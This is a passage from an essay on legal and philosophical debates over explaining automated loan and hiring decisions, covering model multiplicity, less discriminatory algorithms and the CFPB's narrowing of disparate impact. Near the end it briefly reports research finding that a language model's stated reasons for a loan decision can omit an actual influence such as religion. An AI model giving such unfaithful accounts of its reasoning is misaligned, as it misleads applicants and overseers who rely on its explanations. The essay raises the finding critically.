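The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. Companies may now generally make significant decisions without human involvement, though stricter conditions apply if they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must give people information about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. People also keep the right to meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may consider the EU court's 2025 ruling on explanations but don't have to follow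 it, so they could accept a vaguer explanation than courts in EU countries can.

Quebec's private-sector privacy law is closer to American credit law. If a company makes a decision by automated processing alone, the person can ask for the reasons and for "the principal factors and parameters" behind it. They can also correct the data and put their case to an employee who can review the decision. Like Regulation B, the law does not specify how a company should identify the principal factors.

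Brazil's data protection law gives people a right to have automated decisions reviewed, but the president vetoed a requirement that a human conduct the review. A company must explain its criteria and procedures unless doing so would reveal trade secrets. If it refuses on that ground, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

### Less discriminatory models

Multiplicity can help people who challenge a lender's whole model as discriminatory. American law recognises disparate impact, a form of discrimination in which a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The person suing must first show the harm. The decision maker can then defend the practice by showing it serves a legitimate need. The person suing can still win by showing that another practice would serve that need with less harm to the group.

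Model A might disadvantage women if they more often return to work after a career break and so have fewer years in their present job. Suppose the lender tests Models A and C on 1,000 past borrowers, half of them women.

| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 300 of 500 | 285 of 500 |
| Women approved | 210 of 500 | 265 of 500 |
| Approved borrowers who defaulted | 80 | 100 |
| Refused borrowers who repaid | 120 | 100 |

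Both models are wrong about 200 people, but Model C cuts the gap in approval rates from 18 percentage points to 4. The lender can no longer defend Model A on accuracy, but it can still point out that Model C approves 20 more people who default. If a default costs four times as much as rejecting a good borrower, Model C's mistakes are about 14% more expensive. Someone challenging Model A would then have to find out whether a higher passing score for Model C would lower that cost without widening the gap again.

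Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that lenders, employers and landlords should have a legal duty to search for equally accurate models that discriminate less. Since equally accurate models nearly always exist, a developer that finds a disparity can probably reduce it with little loss of accuracy. The developer also has the data and the model, which the people affected lack.

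*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a search method for linear models. The user sets limits on false positives and false negatives, and the program searches within those limits for the model with the smallest gap between groups. It either returns a less discriminatory model or certifies that no linear one exists within the limits. A lender could use that certificate in its defence, although a less discriminatory model of another kind might still exist.

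A model that looks fairer on past records may not be fairer to new applicants, especially if someone picked it from thousands of candidates because it showed a small gap between groups. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) conclude in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no purely numerical definition of such an algorithm will work and that courts will have to ask whether the search for one was reasonable. American lenders generally may not ask applicants for ordinary consumer loans about their race, so tests for racial gaps often have to rely on guesses from names and addresses.

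### Where enforcement stands

This argument is now much weaker in American credit law. Regulation B had referred to disparate impact, which it called the "effects test", since 1977, according to NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes the test's removal. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The CFPB then removed the test from Regulation B and added a statement that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the CFPB adopted the change as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The change took effect on 21 July 2026.

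Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Model C is much weaker evidence of intent. A lender that chose Model A because it turns away more women would be breaking the law, but someone would have to prove that motive, and the lender may never have looked for an alternative.

Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the act, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* leaves that question open. Other laws still allow the argument. Congress wrote the disparate impact test for employment into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages, allows disparate impact claims. States can enforce their own discrimination laws, and Colorado's new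 act expressly leaves companies liable under Colorado's. A woman refused a mortgage or a job therefore has a better chance of using Model C against the decision than one refused a personal loan, though she would probably have to sue before she could see the data needed to find that model.

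## Whether people should have a right to explanation at all

Legislators disagree about whether someone refused by a machine may demand an explanation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the right to explanation in the European Union now has definite content, while the United States has no general right and India has none. Philosophers disagree too, and several have recently argued that people have no moral right to such explanations, or that something else would protect them better.

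### Planning and speaking up

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model that rated teachers and helped the city decide whom to fire. Teachers could not find anyone to explain why their colleagues had lost their jobs. Kate Vredenburgh uses this case in *The Right to Explanation* to argue that people need what she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to have a say in the rules they live under, to plan around them, and to hold decision makers accountable for mistakes and unfairness.

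Vredenburgh understands a right as a limit on what decision makers may do. It must protect an important and widespread interest, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only tolerable burdens. The interest in self-advocacy is strongest where people can't realistically avoid an institution, such as a welfare office, or a lender in a society where people need credit to get ahead.

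One objection to a right to explanation is that people need only evidence of unfairness, which is easier to provide. Kyle Behm's father filed a discrimination complaint based on his son's "red" score, though nobody had explained the rejections. Vredenburgh replies that the father was a lawyer, and that most people without such help would never have complained. Someone rejected for a job because of a credit score may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this use is doubtful. To object, they need to know why the employer thinks the score is relevant.

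Vredenburgh wants decision makers to state their rules in general terms, give the reasons for them, and tell people what tends to cause good outcomes in the population. She is not asking for counterfactuals computed from a model. The lender would tell the applicant that it scores income, debt and years in the job, why it thinks each of them predicts repayment, and what generally helps borrowers repay.

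This largely avoids the problem of choosing one counterfactual. The applicant learns that debt counts, so she has a reason to check the figure on file. The problem returns if the lender uses a neural network. Vredenburgh suggests explaining such models through simpler ones that give the same outputs, but several simple models may imitate the network about equally well, and the lender can pick the one it likes. Even with Model A, the lender can explain why the model rewards years in the job, but not why a year earns five points when Model C gives two and predicts just as well.

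General explanations take fewer resources to provide than personal ones, but they are less useful and may not help a particular person. Vredenburgh would combine general explanations with free expert help in using them. In Australia, a welfare algorithm spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, so many seasonal workers were wrongly told that they owed the government money. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without an explanation of their own case. Vredenburgh concludes that institutions should not use a system if its decisions can do serious harm and nobody can explain it well enough for people to follow its rules.

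### Whether an explanation can give the real reason

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that good explanations would help people plan and check for unfairness, but doubts that automated systems can supply them. An explanation has to identify something that made a difference to the decision, in as much detail as the person needs. If a bank refuses a mortgage because of a short loan history, knowing that reason is enough for an applicant who wants to try again, but judging whether the refusal was fair also requires knowing why loan history counts. A long history may indicate that a person uses credit responsibly, or only that they are well off, which would be a worse ground for a decision.

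People are asking for the kind of reasons a bank manager could give. Taylor thinks a model has no such reasons, and compares the request to asking a cloud why it rained. The company may have reasons, but it often keeps them secret. Taylor also doubts that anyone can reliably find out what made the difference to a complex model's decision.

That last doubt seems too strong. However complicated the model is, a lender can change an application and rerun the model to see whether the decision changes. An explanation can also leave out most of the mechanism and still be true. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* gives the example of a driver whose engine died because he forgot to press the clutch pedal.

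The applicant faces a difficulty because too many factors made a difference to Model A's decision. A higher income, a lower debt or more years in the job would each have changed it. Taylor answers that the right explanation depends on what the person wants to know, but this helps only if the lender asks the applicant what that is.

Equally accurate models strengthen Taylor's point about reasons. If one model uses loan history and another predicts just as well without it, the bank can't defend using loan history as necessary for accuracy. Any reason for preferring the first model has to come from the people who chose it. Black and colleagues propose that developers write down their requirements in advance, which would at least put such reasons on record.

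Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it without knowing how it reached its decisions. Judging outcomes avoids the choice between explanations, because approval rates are the same whichever counterfactual the lender reports. An auditor can also use competing models, by comparing the gaps that Models A and C produce between groups.

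Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individuals. A system can have good results overall and still wrongly refuse an individual applicant. Lenders also don't learn whether the people they refused would have repaid them, so their records show bad loans much more clearly than mistaken refusals.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) concludes that AI should not largely replace human decision makers and leave people only to check its outputs. If a loan officer really makes the decision, the officer can explain it even after consulting an opaque model. But an officer who nearly always follows the model's score can't add much to whatever explanation the model provides.

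### What institutions can be asked to provide

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases such a right is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar ones in social and scientific policy. A health authority, for example, may use an epidemic model to set rules for millions of people without explaining the model's output to each of them. As Huang and Grote describe the general complaint, a right to explanation demands more transparency than service industries, public policy or even the best science offers.

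Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation.

The number of possible counterfactuals strengthens the case for showing people their files rather than explaining decisions, at least for finding mistakes in the records. Suppose 60 of 1,000 refused applicants have one wrong figure on file, equally often for income, debt or years in the job. If the lender gives each person a counterfactual about one of these features, picked at random, only about 20 of the 60 will hear about the figure that is wrong. If the lender showed everyone their file, all 60 would have the wrong figure in front of them.

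The argument is weaker for forbidden grounds such as race. A file can record someone's race correctly without showing that it changed the decision. An audit that compares groups would catch many such cases, but it could miss a rule that affects few people, such as one in which race matters only in combination with sex. The rarity of such cases is also a questionable reason to deny a right. Courts owe reasons to everyone they convict, including the guilty, because nobody knows in advance which verdicts are mistaken. Vredenburgh cites due process and employment law as evidence that it is practical for institutions to give reasons.

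Cordasco and Véliz object that explanations can make decisions worse. To be useful for self-advocacy, an explanation must be true and open to independent checking. They argue that this requirement conflicts with accuracy where decision makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. The interest in self-advocacy therefore can't support a general right to explanation by itself, although legality, fairness or trust may still require explanations in some settings.

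Having many good models helps defenders of the right on this point. If one of the equally accurate models is as simple as Model A, the lender can use it and explain it without losing accuracy. A decision maker should therefore look for such a model before claiming that explanations would reduce accuracy. It may well find one for loans but not for reading X-rays.

Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether people hold algorithms to a stricter standard of transparency than they hold each other. A loan officer can't state exactly how much weight she gave to debt, and the reasons she offers may not be her real ones. Her decisions can also have many explanations. If she had refused the applicant, either a higher income or a lower debt might have changed her mind, and a colleague might have approved the loan. So multiplicity alone doesn't justify a stricter standard for algorithms.

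Vredenburgh applies the right to human bureaucracies as well, which avoids the charge of a double standard. She adds that the standard for algorithms should be at least as strict, because computer scientists have made them easier to explain. A lender can run Model A again with only the debt changed, but a loan officer can't forget the first application and decide afresh. A model may also repeat one mistake in thousands of cases, which makes finding it more valuable.

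### Leaving the checking to experts

Huang and Grote report that Grote and Paulo argued in 2025 that people need statistical training and knowledge of the field to interpret explanations of algorithms correctly, and that most people lack both. Grote and Paulo want independent institutions to establish that a model is safe, much as regulators do for medicines. Patients don't have to read clinical trials before taking a pill, and the regulator protects them whether or not they could understand the trials.

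Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, had already warned that individual rights in privacy law place an unreasonable burden on ordinary people, and they feared that a right to explanation would give people the illusion of a remedy. They would keep such rights but pay more attention to other measures, including impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on people's behalf.

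Multiplicity makes explanations even harder for people to use. An applicant who hears that an income of 50,000 would have been enough must also realise that the lender picked this answer from many true ones. But some of the difficulty comes from how lenders present the information. In the experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues, people answered far more questions correctly when they saw ranges instead of single values.

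With expert approval, no one has to choose an explanation, but someone still has to choose a model. A regulator that tested only accuracy would have to approve Models A, B and C, and the applicant would still not know why Model A should be used to decide her case. The comparison with medicines is also imperfect, because a patient who reacts badly to one approved drug can ask the doctor for another, while the applicant can't ask the lender to use Model C. But a regulator, unlike an applicant, could make lenders test how often their good models give different decisions and say what they do about the people affected.

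Huang and Grote, one of whom co-wrote the proposal for expert approval, object that it takes away people's power to act. They make the same objection to judging systems only by their effects on society and to denying the right altogether. This matters for the applicant whose debt record is out of date. Even if a regulator is right to approve Model A, the lender would still refuse her because of a wrong figure that she is best placed to notice. However, her case is a clearer argument for a right to see her file and appeal than for a right to a counterfactual.

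Explanations can also reduce a person's freedom. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that a counterfactual gives people more power to get what they want, but also gives whoever selects it power over them. She imagines a child protection agency that uses an algorithm to tell parents what they must change to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol, getting mental health treatment or moving house. With so much at stake, the parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. If any of several changes would have been enough, the agency has in effect chosen which part of their lives they must change.

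Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system by standards that citizens set through politics, so that the public can challenge it together. Officials would no longer steer each family by choosing which counterfactual to show them. But parents who accept the system's standards may still believe that it misjudged their family, and to contest the decision they need information about their case. The what-if queries that Huang and Grote propose would let parents choose which changes to ask about.

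### Justifying the decision instead

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) defends a broad right to explanation but wants it to include a legal justification. Most technical methods of explanation serve developers, and lawyers shown their output in earlier studies were unsure how to use it. Górski separates how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that leads from them to her judgment, but she doesn't have to report her brain activity or mood. If she relies on an expert, she can't just write that the expert decided. Likewise, a bank that relies on a credit score should give applicants an argument they can answer.

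Under this proposal, it matters less which counterfactual is closest, because the lender has to show that its reasons support the refusal. But lenders can choose between justifications too. The lender could use Model A and justify refusing the applicant by saying that her debt is as much as half her income, or use Model C and justify approving her by saying that her income is twice her debt.

One way to test a justification is to apply it to other people. Model A approves someone who earns 60,000, owes 30,000 and has been in the job for two years, although this person's debt is also half their income. The lender must then find a better reason or explain why the higher income makes the difference. The applicant could make this argument only if she, or someone acting for her, could see how the lender treated others.

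A justification can also sound acceptable while hiding what drove the decision. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, with logical rules added to support their reasoning. Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *Can large language models help solve the cost problem*, also consider using such models to make explanations affordable. But Arcuschin and colleagues found that the reasons a language model gives for a loan decision can leave out an influence such as the applicant's religion, and these reasons can still pass as a justification. A lender would have to check that the reasons it gives are the ones that decided the case, which requires technical testing that a legal argument can't replace.

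In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) set a more demanding standard, under which an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct. They argue that this serves fairness, planning and contesting better than transparency does. In the applicant's case, a lender would need to show why Model A's refusal is right and Model C's approval is wrong. It can't do this by citing accuracy, since the two models are equally accurate. If it has no other evidence about her, it can't meet the standard, and she has a good reason to ask for a review.
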